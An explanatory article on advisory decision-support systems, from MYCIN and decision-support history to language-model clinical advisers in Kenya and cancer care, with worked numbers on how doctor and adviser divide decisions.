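# Decision-support systems that advise people and learn from their decisions

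## What an advisory knowledge-based system is

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that stores knowledge of a field explicitly, separate from the procedure that reasons with it. Some of these programs act on their own conclusions, but an advisory system only recommends, warns or criticises, and a person makes the decision. Hospitals, child-welfare agencies, courts, air-defence crews and employment offices have used advisory systems. If an organisation records each case, the advice, the decision and the outcome, it can also use those records to correct the system, so that users' decisions help shape its later advice.

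### The store and the procedure

The usual names for the parts come from Stanford University in the 1970s. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book on a program that advised doctors about infections, divides such a system into a knowledge base and an inference engine. The knowledge base stores facts and associations about the subject, and the inference engine is the procedure that applies them to a particular case. In the Stanford programs, most entries in the knowledge base were conditional rules. For example, if a patient has diabetes and the prescription contains an oral steroid, a rule for checking prescriptions might conclude that the doctor should reconsider the steroid. Other knowledge bases hold past cases or documents.

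The engine matches the facts of a case against the "if" parts of the rules and draws the "then" parts, whatever the subject. It contains nothing about diabetes or steroids itself. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes how far this separation can go. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford wanted a program, PUFF, to interpret breathing tests at a medical centre in San Francisco. The engineers took the infections program, replaced its rules about infectious disease with 55 rules about lungs, and kept the engine. The job took less than 50 hours of the lung expert's time and under 20 person-weeks of engineering.

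The engineers got those 55 rules from one physiologist by running 100 selected cases, examining the wrong diagnoses, and adding or repairing rules. No medical textbook contained them. Feigenbaum concluded from such work that a program's performance comes mainly from specialist knowledge and secondarily from the method of inference. A set of lecture slides, *Knowledge Based Systems Concepts Techniques Examples* (1985), expressed the same idea as an instruction to programmers: "Don't tell the program what to do, tell it what to know."

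### From managers' terminals to language models

Business schools had meanwhile reached the idea of an adviser from a different starting point. In *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems*, Power describes SAGE, an American air-defence network completed in 1962, as probably the first computer system to support decisions with data. But he places the turning point at Harvard in 1966, when Michael Scott Morton had marketing and production managers use an interactive model on a screen to plan the manufacture of laundry equipment.

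The theory followed in *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Morton, 1971), which examined what decisions a computer could take over. Gorry and Morton called a decision structured if someone can write down rules for every phase of it: noticing the problem, working out possible solutions and choosing among them. A computer can make such decisions alone. If rules can't be written for some phase, the manager has to supply the judgement, and the computer can at most supply models and data. Unstructured decisions can become structured over time. Reordering stock, for example, was skilled work for a well-paid middle manager until a formula did it better, on average, for standard items. Gorry and Morton expected plenty of unstructured problems to replace those that became structured.

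Historians disagree about who named the field. Power finds the first use of "decision support system" in Gorry and Scott Morton's article of autumn 1971. Averweg, in *Historical Overview of Decision Support Systems (DSS)*, credits Peter Keen with coining the term in the late 1970s. Gorry and Scott Morton's working paper of February 1971 still uses "management decision systems", so if Power is right, they changed the name between the draft and the printed article. Who coined the term matters less than the definition Keen and Scott Morton gave in 1978, that computer aids can be of value but the manager's judgement is essential.

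The Stanford work on infections began with a similar idea, a program that would monitor doctors' antibiotic prescriptions and warn of inappropriate ones. The group soon saw that such a program would need an expert's knowledge, and built a consultation program. Their 1973 grant application already included the aim of having specialists teach the system the rules they used in practice. Commercial tools followed in the 1980s. According to Power, by 1992 developers could choose among 29 expert-system shells (inference engines with empty knowledge bases) for IBM personal computers alone.

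Advisory systems today are often language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that answer questions in prose. Many first search a store of documents, such as a hospital's treatment guidelines, and compose the answer from what they find. The document store is a knowledge base in the old sense, since the hospital can change the advice by replacing a guideline. But the model also holds much medical knowledge in its numerical parameters, where an editor can't find a rule and delete it. A closer ancestor of these systems may be what Power calls document-driven decision support, in which a search engine finds policies and specifications for a manager.

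Language models have also made it much easier to build systems that act instead of only advising. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, observed that large general-purpose models lend themselves more readily to arrangements in which the machine acts and people monitor it. Programming has since moved in that direction. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) reports a human approval step in 36 per cent of the coding-agent loops in a public collection, concentrated on destructive actions, financial actions, and actions that affect live or outside systems.

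### Who makes the decision

What happens when the person does nothing distinguishes an adviser from a system that acts by itself. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person a gate if no decision can be made without a human contribution, and a switch if the system produces decisions by default and the person can only stop or alter them. An older scale of automation puts a computer that carries out its suggestion once a human approves on a neighbouring level to one that gives the human a limited time to veto, but Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between them. If every prescription needs a doctor's signature, the doctor is a gate. If the hospital reprogrammed the software to cancel a flagged prescription unless the doctor objected within a minute, the doctor would become a switch, though the rules would be the same and the screen might be too.

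The test shows who is causally necessary but not whether anyone is thinking, and Baum and Laux accept that a compulsory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it has become. *Metis AI* (2026) criticises arrangements in which a program produces a full recommendation and a person approves or rejects it. To reject it, the reviewer has to overturn a whole way of framing the case, with less information than the system had and in an institution that favours approval. The paper favours having the person perform the task while the program supplies analysis. The program fits the definition of an adviser in both arrangements, but an official who signs a finished recommendation is more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without adequate checking, than a doctor who writes her own prescription and then sees a warning.

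Advice can also count as a decision in law. Baum and Laux cite the *SCHUFA* case, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

### One case round the loop

Natarajan and colleagues illustrate the whole cycle with a small medical case in which a physician treats a diabetic patient for a knee injury and prescribes an oral steroid for the pain. The case has six steps when it includes the record-keeping and updating that a learning adviser needs.

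1. The case reaches the adviser: the prescription, together with whatever the patient's file contains about diabetes.
2. The adviser gives its advice, a suggestion that the physician reconsider the steroid because of the diabetes.
3. The physician decides. She may keep the steroid because the pain is acute. Or she may change the prescription, because the patient had never mentioned the diabetes.
4. The hospital stores a decision record with the case, the advice, her decision and, if she gave one, her reason. If she kept the steroid, the entry is an override, a recorded decision not to follow the advice.
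5. The outcome emerges over the following days: the patient's blood sugar stays within safe limits or it does not.
6. Someone updates the knowledge base, perhaps by narrowing the rule so that it no longer fires for short courses in acute pain. In other systems a learning program adjusts a statistical model.

An organisation can use an advisory system without learning from people's decisions or their results. A hospital, for example, can install one, keep no record of overrides and never follow up patients, and the warnings on the screen will look the same as if it had done both.

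### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

The phrase "human in the loop" obscures this difference because people use it both when a person approves each decision before it takes effect and when a person's feedback teaches the system. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) notes that the phrase often refers to training with human input, and distinguishes this from decisions in which the machine assists and a person makes the final decision. Baum and Laux contrast an annotator, who repeatedly labels the examples a learning program is least certain about, with a manager who can in theory override a hiring recommendation. The annotator's labels affect the system's future answers without deciding anyone's case, whereas the manager decides a case but may not teach the system anything.

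When the next version of an advisory system learns from a doctor's overrides, each override is both a decision about a patient's care and a lesson for the system. This is efficient but also hazardous. If the doctor dismisses a sound warning because the ward is busy, the patient bears the consequences and the system may learn from the mistake.

The two kinds of system also need different evaluations. Natarajan and colleagues point out that a system that makes decisions for people to correct is usually judged by its accuracy. They want an advisory system to be judged by its effect on people's decisions and, in medicine, on patients' health. They would rename the advisory arrangement "AI-in-the-loop", because the physician's work would continue without the program.

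In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that most deployed decision systems contain no loop, which they define as a path that returns to where it began. Their example of a loop is a remotely operated undersea machine, drawn in 1978 by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues. Information flows from the machine's sensors to a controller, instructions flow back to its motors, and a human supervisor can join the circuit. In most deployed decision systems, they argue, information comes in from many sources and a decision goes out, but nothing routinely returns to the sources. Saying that a person beside this one-way process is "in the loop" therefore suggests control that may not exist. Wilson and colleagues call this practice humanwashing, after greenwashing.

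They recognize interactive machine learning as the one real learning loop among decision systems. In it, people's feedback improves the program's later classifications. But they consider such systems far from being deployed where the consequences are serious, and they add that learning loops were never designed to provide oversight.

Wilson and colleagues argue from concepts and did not survey deployed systems, so their argument cannot establish how many lack a return path. They seem to be right about the moment of decision, because a model that finished its training last year will give the next family the same risk score whatever a caseworker did this morning. But their claim about deployment is too sweeping. Laboratory pathologists have for decades corrected working systems case by case through ripple-down rules, a method in which the expert adds an exception when the system reaches a wrong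 conclusion. A slow return path should count too, such as the one Baum and Laux describe, in which reviewers read logs daily or weekly and then adjust a system's parameters or trigger retraining. To establish whether a given advisory system has a loop, we have to check whether any recorded decision or outcome has ever changed its later advice, and by what route.

### A prescribing adviser in numbers

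In a hypothetical hospital, doctors write 1,000 prescriptions, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are safe. The adviser flags 80 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 120 of the safe ones. A doctor who checks the same prescriptions without seeing the flags stops 70 of the harmful ones and 45 of the safe ones.

| | Harmful prescriptions missed | Safe prescriptions flagged or stopped | Total errors |
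|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 100 − 80 = 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Doctor alone | 100 − 70 = 30 | 45 | 75 |

The doctor makes just over half as many errors as the adviser but lets more harm through. Needless stops and missed dangers count equally in the totals, which no hospital would accept for long.

The example also assumes that the doctor and the adviser err independently. The doctor stops 70 per cent of harmful prescriptions, whether or not the adviser would have flagged them. She therefore stops 14 of the 20 that the adviser misses, and the other six get past both. She also stops 5 per cent of safe prescriptions, including six of the 120 that the adviser wrongly flags. Both are therefore wrong on 12 prescriptions in 1,000. Real pairs are probably both wrong more often, since they often work from the same incomplete file.

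### Decisions and outcomes as labels

To test or train an adviser on old cases, someone has to attach a right answer, called a label, to each case. In medicine, the label can be a decision (what the doctor did) or an outcome (what later proved true of the patient).

The choice changes the results. Suppose the invented hospital grades its adviser against the doctor's decisions. The two disagree when only one of them is wrong, which is the adviser in 128 cases (140 − 12) and the doctor in 63 (75 − 12). The test therefore counts 191 adviser errors instead of the actual 140, and it misses the 12 cases in which both were wrong. A new program that copied all the doctor's decisions would get a perfect score despite making 75 errors.

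PUFF's builders tested the program against the expert physiologist's decisions by comparing the two sets of readings on 150 new cases. Feigenbaum reported agreement of roughly 90 to 100 per cent, depending on the disease and on how close a match they required. That is good evidence that the program reproduced the physiologist's readings, but it does not show how often the physiologist was right about the patients' lungs.

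Outcomes are closer to what a hospital cares about, but they take longer to learn, and some can never be learned. In the invented example, the doctor stops 115 prescriptions. No patient takes those drugs as written, so no record can show which of them would have done harm. Readers know that 70 of the 115 were dangerous only because that number is given as part of the example.

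## How the system forms and states its advice

MYCIN, a Stanford program, used hundreds of conditional rules to advise doctors about infections. A doctor typed answers to its questions about one patient and received a list of likely organisms and a recommended drug treatment. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, examined how well such rules suit a program that acts as a consultant.

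### A consultation step by step

Under MYCIN's rule 50, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that the organism is *Bacteroides* if the patient has a primary bacteraemia (a bacterial infection of the blood), the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut.

A program can run such rules in two directions. In forward chaining, which *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* also calls data-directed inference, the program starts from the known facts and draws whatever conclusions follow. MYCIN mostly used backward chaining, which starts from the question and looks for facts that would answer it.

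1. The goal is to identify the organism. The engine collects every rule whose conclusion concerns an organism's identity, including rule 50.
2. It takes the first condition of rule 50. If the type of infection is still unknown, finding it becomes a subgoal. The engine looks for the type of infection in general, instead of testing only for primary bacteraemia, so that other rules can use the answer.
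3. It collects the rules that conclude something about the type of infection and works through their conditions in the same way.
4. When the rules can't supply a fact, the program asks the doctor.
5. If any condition fails, the engine drops rule 50. If all three hold, it records the evidence for *Bacteroides* and moves on to the next rule about identity.

The engine keeps trying rules after one succeeds, because most rules give only partial evidence and another rule may point to a different organism.

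### Adding up partial evidence

MYCIN expressed the strength of evidence as a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A rule contributed its own strength multiplied by the certainty of its least certain condition. Rule 50, for example, had a strength of 0.7. If the doctor was sure of its first two conditions but entered the gut as the route of infection with a certainty of 0.8, the rule contributed 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

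When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *a* and *b*, the combined factor is *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). The second rule closes a fraction *b* of the gap between *a* and 1, which represents certainty. With factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 and the second closes half of it, giving 0.8. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the combined factor never exceeds 1. An expert could therefore add a rule without revising the numbers in all the others.

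The same formula gives the chance that at least one of two independent events will happen, but the two rules may not be independent. If both rest on the same laboratory result, the program counts that result twice, and 0.8 is too high.

### "Why" and "how"

In *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (1977), Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected experts and non-experts to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions. A doctor who didn't see the point of one of MYCIN's questions could type WHY. MYCIN then displayed the rule it was trying to apply and the conclusion that would follow if the rule applied. Typing WHY again moved the explanation one step closer to the original goal. Typing HOW after a conclusion displayed the rules that had produced it.

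These explanations accurately showed the rule the engine had used, but they couldn't give a reason that nobody had stored. William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, later illustrated this with a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The program could display the rule but had no information about the reason for it, the drug's effect on growing teeth. A doctor would need that reason to judge when an exception was safe.

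### A good score and no users

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published an evaluation of MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Eight specialists from outside Stanford judged treatments chosen by the program and by several human prescribers, without knowing which was which. They found MYCIN's choices acceptable in 65 per cent of their ratings, while five specialists on the Stanford faculty scored between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent. MYCIN did at least as well as the Stanford specialists on these cases, but there were only ten, and the evaluators evidently disagreed a great deal about what was acceptable. The study also did not measure what happened to patients.

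MYCIN never entered routine use. A National Academies chapter on expert systems calls it a classic that was not actively used. The usual explanations are practical: its rules covered only a few kinds of infection, it needed a research computer that most hospitals didn't have, and a consultation required a busy doctor to type answers to a long series of questions, many already answered in the patient's chart.

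### Woods's objection to consultation

David Woods thought the more basic problem was the form of the advice. In a consultation, the machine proposes a solution, while in critiquing, the person states a plan and the machine comments on it. The prescribing adviser is critiquing when it questions a steroid that the physician has already chosen. Designers were trying critiquing by 1983. That year, Perry Miller described ATTENDING, a program that commented on a physician's plan for anaesthesia, and Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted a consultation system to critique plans too.

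In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described a hypothetical consultant program. The user starts a session, the machine controls the questions and offers a solution, perhaps with a justification, and the user accepts or overrides it. Woods argued that designers of such a program concentrate on making the machine usually right and leave the user the jobs they haven't automated, which are gathering data for the machine and filtering out its poor solutions.

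A user who can only accept or reject the machine's solution is still responsible for the result. Woods expected such users to end up rejecting everything, or else never overriding the machine because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Referring a patient to a human specialist doesn't create the same problem, because authority and responsibility usually pass to the specialist together. Judging the machine's solutions also takes skill, and Woods noted that researchers knew very little about how well people distinguish good ones from bad. Users could work out their own answers and compare them with the machine's, but that would duplicate its work.

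He also complained that users read meaning into the size of the differences between the confidence values such programs print, although the values usually show only which conclusion ranks higher.

Woods drew his evidence about good advice from studies of people who sought help from university computing advisers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for particular facts, thought about them and delivered a solution, often to a narrower problem than the user had. In the better sessions, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods wanted programs to warn users about missing prerequisites, remind them of relevant information and report side effects. Critiquing and graphic displays of the problem were two ways to do this.

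Designers at the time tended to treat doctors' reluctance as separate from the program's accuracy and to address it with better data entry or extra reports. Woods thought the reluctance often came from a bad division of work between doctor and program. That may partly explain why MYCIN wasn't used on the wards, though slow typing and a narrow set of rules would have been enough to keep it out of use. Woods also left readers to judge how closely real programs matched his hypothetical one. When a program critiques a doctor's plan, she still has to filter its advice by deciding whether each warning is sound, but she can test the warning against her own plan and her reasons for it.

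### Rules drafted by a language model

Both consultation and critiquing need a knowledge base that somebody keeps current. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, maintains nearly 90 guidelines and updated them more than 200 times in one year. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Color Health that identifies the tests newly diagnosed cancer patients still need before treatment. A language model drafts the system's rules.

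A language model reads a guideline and extracts the possible recommendations, the patient facts each one depends on, and a logical formula that connects them. Experts review the result. When a patient's records arrive, a language model answers each factual question with yes, no or unknown and cites the sentences it used. A clinician can correct the answers. Ordinary software then evaluates the formulas, so the same answers always produce the same recommendations. A language model writes a summary of the reasons. A hospital can place its own rules above the national ones, but Al-Dajani and colleagues warn that a local rule may unintentionally override part of a national one.

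The system was tested on the records of 100 patients with breast or colon cancer, once with the records available at diagnosis and once with those available just before treatment. A primary-care doctor changed 260 of its 12,532 factual answers (2.1 per cent) and 135 of its 2,971 recommended tests (4.5 per cent). The reported accuracy of above 95 per cent is based on these corrections.

There is some reason to doubt that figure. Color employed the reviewing doctor and most of the paper's writers. The method also counts only the errors that this one doctor noticed. A breast-cancer case had about 89 factual answers, and the median time to approve them was 5.2 minutes, or about 3.5 seconds per answer. At that speed, the doctor could easily miss a plausible wrong answer, which would then be counted as correct.

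In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) used language models to draft facts for human experts to correct. The facts were written in Prolog, a logic programming language, and covered general topics such as the writer H. P. Lovecraft. Of the 250 facts they checked, 99.2 per cent were correct, and they calculate with 95 per cent confidence that the true share is at least 90.6 per cent. This kind of check finds false entries but not missing ones, so a reviewer who approves every rule in a draft may not notice that it omits one from the guideline it was drawn from.

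### Answers from retrieved documents

Systems that search guidelines instead of turning them into rules usually use retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the guidelines into passages and represents each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the language model's input. The model then writes an answer, often with citations that the doctor can open.

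The search may find a passage about the wrong group of patients or from an outdated edition, and the model may add a dose that appears in none of the passages. Al-Dajani and colleagues also consider it difficult to make a model reliably apply a hospital's own logic when the hospital supplies it only at the time of the question. Some systems retrieve past decisions instead of guidelines.

### AI Consult in Kenya

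A system at Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, is the best-studied recent example of critiquing by a language model. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's development. In 2019 and 2020, Penda built decision trees into its record software to give reminders about some common conditions. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year, with help from other quality programmes, but the trees covered only a small part of what the clinicians saw. In February 2024, Penda added a language model that reviewed a visit when the clinician pressed a button. Clinicians did so in about 60 per cent of visits.

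AI Consult, the January 2025 version, runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on. It sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with a summary of guidelines and some examples of good responses. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green produces only a tick. Yellow produces a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red produces a pop-up that she must acknowledge, though she may leave her plan unchanged.

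Much of the design work went into deciding when the review should run and what should trigger a red alert. Penda first tried running the review when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In early tests, gaps in the medical history also triggered too many red alerts. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but recording all of them would have changed the clinics' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold.

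Penda gave AI Consult to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had it. The main results cover seven weeks in March and April 2025.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
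|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 |

The treatment figures suggest that the raters saw treatment errors in about 57 per cent of visits without the tool and 49 per cent with it. Both rates are high, and the raters often disagreed. Two physicians judging whether a visit contained a treatment error had an agreement score of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters also judged written records, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes instead of the care. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8 per cent in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

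Seventeen of the 18 people who wrote the study worked for Penda or OpenAI. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who rated the visits.

The tool's effect also depended on management. At first, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. After Penda coached the clinicians and showed each one how she ranked against colleagues, the share fell to 20 per cent among those with the tool. Clinicians could still refuse the tool's advice, but Penda was now measuring how often they did. This differs considerably from Woods's picture of a person in charge who consults a machine as she sees fit.

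In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without AI Consult and compared how often treatment failed. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favoured the tool, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is also consistent with no effect.

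The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest improvement, so its results make a large short-term benefit unlikely. An expert panel again rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better with AI Consult. The evidence that it improves what clinicians write down is now fairly strong, but it is still unclear whether it makes patients better. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to follow the advice, which may have weakened the effect compared with the earlier study. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial.

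### Where the advice fails

When an adviser raises no objection, the user can't tell whether it checked the plan and found nothing wrong or has no rule for the problem. In the invented hospital, the adviser leaves 800 of the 1,000 prescriptions unflagged, and 20 of those are harmful. AI Consult's green tick is much less dependable. Korom and colleagues found that physicians saw treatment errors in 33.6 per cent of the visits that ended green for treatment, against 68.1 per cent of those that ended red. For the choice of tests, the colours had no detectable relation to the physicians' ratings. Penda's safety reports include a patient in the first three months of pregnancy who received an unsuitable drug, and AI Consult did not suggest a safer one.

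A rule can also fire in a case its writers didn't anticipate. Color's system recommended a scan for one breast-cancer patient because it treated kidney failure and an enlarged heart as signs that the cancer had spread to other organs. The doctor removed the scan because neither condition came from the cancer. MYCIN had a more basic form of this problem, because it could choose only among organisms its rules mentioned. At Penda, a clinician complained that AI Consult gave red alerts for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

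Knowledge also goes out of date. Color's rule bases carry version numbers, and an expert can replace an outdated rule. Garrido-Merchán and Puente give the example of a model that, about two weeks after Pope Francis died, described him as alive. Giving a model current documents reduces this problem, but somebody has to supply them. Penda's clinicians asked for up-to-date Kenyan guidance on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure, even though the model's instructions contained a summary of guidelines.

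Language models can give fluent but false reasons for their advice, a kind of failure that MYCIN's explanations didn't have. Color's system recommended genetic testing for a breast-cancer patient because she was under 65, but it gave her age as 62 when she was 55. The recommendation was right, so a doctor who checked only that would have missed the error. In another case, the same weakness with dates led the system to classify a 56-year-old patient as over 65, and a rule that depended on that answer would also have given the wrong result.

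Estimates of how often such systems give harmful advice depend heavily on who checks them. Penda's own quality team audited 100 visits with the 2024 version and found no unsafe response. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had a panel of physicians review 1,469 records from July to September of that year. The panel found invented or distorted content in 3.4 per cent of them, mostly misread abbreviations and drug names, and actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 per cent. If 7.8 per cent were also the true rate for the audited visits, an audit of 100 would find no harmful response about three times in 10,000. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, and the two groups of reviewers probably had different ideas of what counts as harm.

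## Dividing a decision between machine and person

In the invented hospital, the adviser catches more of the harmful prescriptions than the doctor (80 against 70), but it also objects to far more of the safe ones (120 against 45). If the hospital gave the whole job to either, it would lose what the other does well. Researchers have proposed general rules for dividing such work since 1951.

### Fitts's list

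The oldest well-known rule comes from a research plan for American air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) compares what people and machines of the time did well in a list of 11 entries. A designer who takes the list literally automates every function that machines perform better and leaves the rest to people, as *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) explains.

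| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling relevant facts at the right time | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
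| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some entries are out of date. A hospital's computers store far more than any doctor remembers, and software now finds patterns in X-ray images. Fitts and his colleagues expected this and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

Their report also said that people are extremely poor at monitoring machines, and that designers might do better to have machines do the monitoring. Its foreword predicted that some readers would disagree and called for research to settle the question. If this view is right, doctors are badly suited to spending the day approving a program's decisions.

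Nehemiah Jordan, an early critic, accepted in 1963 that the facts in the list were correct but rejected the comparison between people and machines. He thought designers should ask how the two complement each other. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that a designer can't simply substitute a machine for a person in one function, because the change creates new strengths and weaknesses in the person. When a hospital installs a program to check for dangerous drug combinations, for example, its doctors also have to judge the program's warnings, and some may stop checking for themselves.

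De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory. They argue that it captures the main regularity in the history of automation, which is that machines take over functions they perform better. They also argue that critics were wrong to treat it as a method for making engineering decisions. They may well be right about history, but the list doesn't help a hospital that has to make such a decision. It also doesn't cover tasks that people and machines both do badly, or equally well. In checking prescriptions, the adviser is better at one half of the task and the doctor at the other.

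### Formulas against experts

A more direct approach is to have people and formulas make the same predictions and compare how often each is right. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the facts in her head, while in statistical prediction a formula or table combines them the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole or a recruit would complete his training. The experts clearly did better in at most one of them.

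William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2000 with 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts did so in 6 to 16 per cent. The experts' experience made little difference. The experts did relatively worse when their information included an interview with the person, which many professionals regard as their best source.

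In a large share of the studies, formulas and people were about equally good. A formula may still be the better choice in those cases because it is cheaper and more consistent. But these results concern how to combine facts once somebody has collected them. A nurse may be the only one who can tell that a patient looks grey and confused, even if a formula should then determine how much weight her observation gets.

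Meehl himself described the best-known exception. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's age, subject and personality that he will very probably go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would abandon the prediction. The formula omits broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data, but anyone can recognise one and see that it will probably keep him at home.

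Doctors often have information of this kind. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a mathematical model of advice. In the model, the person observes the full situation, while the machine observes a representation that may leave things out, such as a doctor's conversation with her patient. In the steroid case from the first section, the physician may know how severe the pain is while the adviser receives only a diagnosis code.

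Letting experts overrule a formula whenever they see a reason to can make decisions worse. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians saw a formula's conclusion and could depart from it. The clinicians found too many exceptions, and their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones. Meehl's example of a good reason to overrule a formula was a broken leg, which is easy to verify and almost settles the question by itself. A doctor's feeling that a patient is different is usually neither easy to verify nor close to decisive.

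### Stages and levels

Both Fitts and Meehl treated a task as something that either a person or a machine performs. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four stages at which a system can help: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can choose how much to automate at each stage.

A ten-level scale that Sheridan helped devise in the 1970s describes how a computer and a person can share the stage of choosing. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless she objects in time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for her, and the levels differ in whether it tells her afterwards. At level 10 it ignores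 her.

The prescribing adviser is highly automated at the first two stages, where it reads the patient's file and applies its rules without help. Its automation is low at the third stage, where it only flags problems with the doctor's choice. A separate pharmacy system may then carry out the order automatically. A single figure such as "40 per cent automated" would therefore be a poor description of the system.

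Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to choose levels of automation first by their effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation and loss of skill, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. They were more willing to automate gathering and analysing information than making risky choices. This is sensible advice, but we also need a definition and some numbers to judge whether a particular doctor and adviser make better decisions together than either does alone.

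### Complementarity in numbers

Let *L* be the average cost of the mistakes that a way of working produces. A person and a machine show complementarity if

*L*(together) < min[*L*(person alone), *L*(machine alone)].

A weaker condition, which researchers call augmentation, is *L*(together) < *L*(person alone). It requires only that the person do better with the machine than without it. The difference matters most when the machine is better than the person, because the person can then improve a great deal with its help and still do worse than the machine would alone.

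One way for the hospital to combine its doctor and adviser is a re-examination policy. The doctor first decides by herself, then looks again at every flagged order she let through. These include 24 of the 30 harmful orders she missed. Suppose she catches 18 of the 24 on the second look but needlessly stops 10 more safe orders. She then misses 12 harmful orders instead of 30 and stops 55 safe ones instead of 45, which makes 67 errors. She makes 75 errors if she ignores the flags, and the adviser alone makes 140, so this policy meets the definition of complementarity if all errors count equally.

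The hospital could also stop every order that either the adviser or the doctor objects to. The only harmful orders to get through would be the six that both miss. But the hospital would also stop 159 safe orders, 120 that the adviser flags and 39 that only the doctor objects to, bringing the total to 165 errors. Or it could stop an order only when both object. The last column below is based on the assumption that a missed harmful order is as bad as 20 needless stops.

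| Policy | Harmful orders missed | Safe orders stopped | Total errors | Cost if one miss equals 20 needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 20 | 120 | 140 | 520 |
| Doctor ignores the flags | 30 | 45 | 75 | 645 |
| Doctor re-examines flagged orders | 12 | 55 | 67 | 295 |
| Stop if either objects | 6 | 159 | 165 | 279 |
| Stop only if both object | 44 | 6 | 50 | 886 |

The policy with the fewest errors lets through 44 of the 100 harmful prescriptions. A hospital that judged its system by accuracy would choose this policy, because safe prescriptions outnumber harmful ones nine to one and the policy rarely interferes with them.

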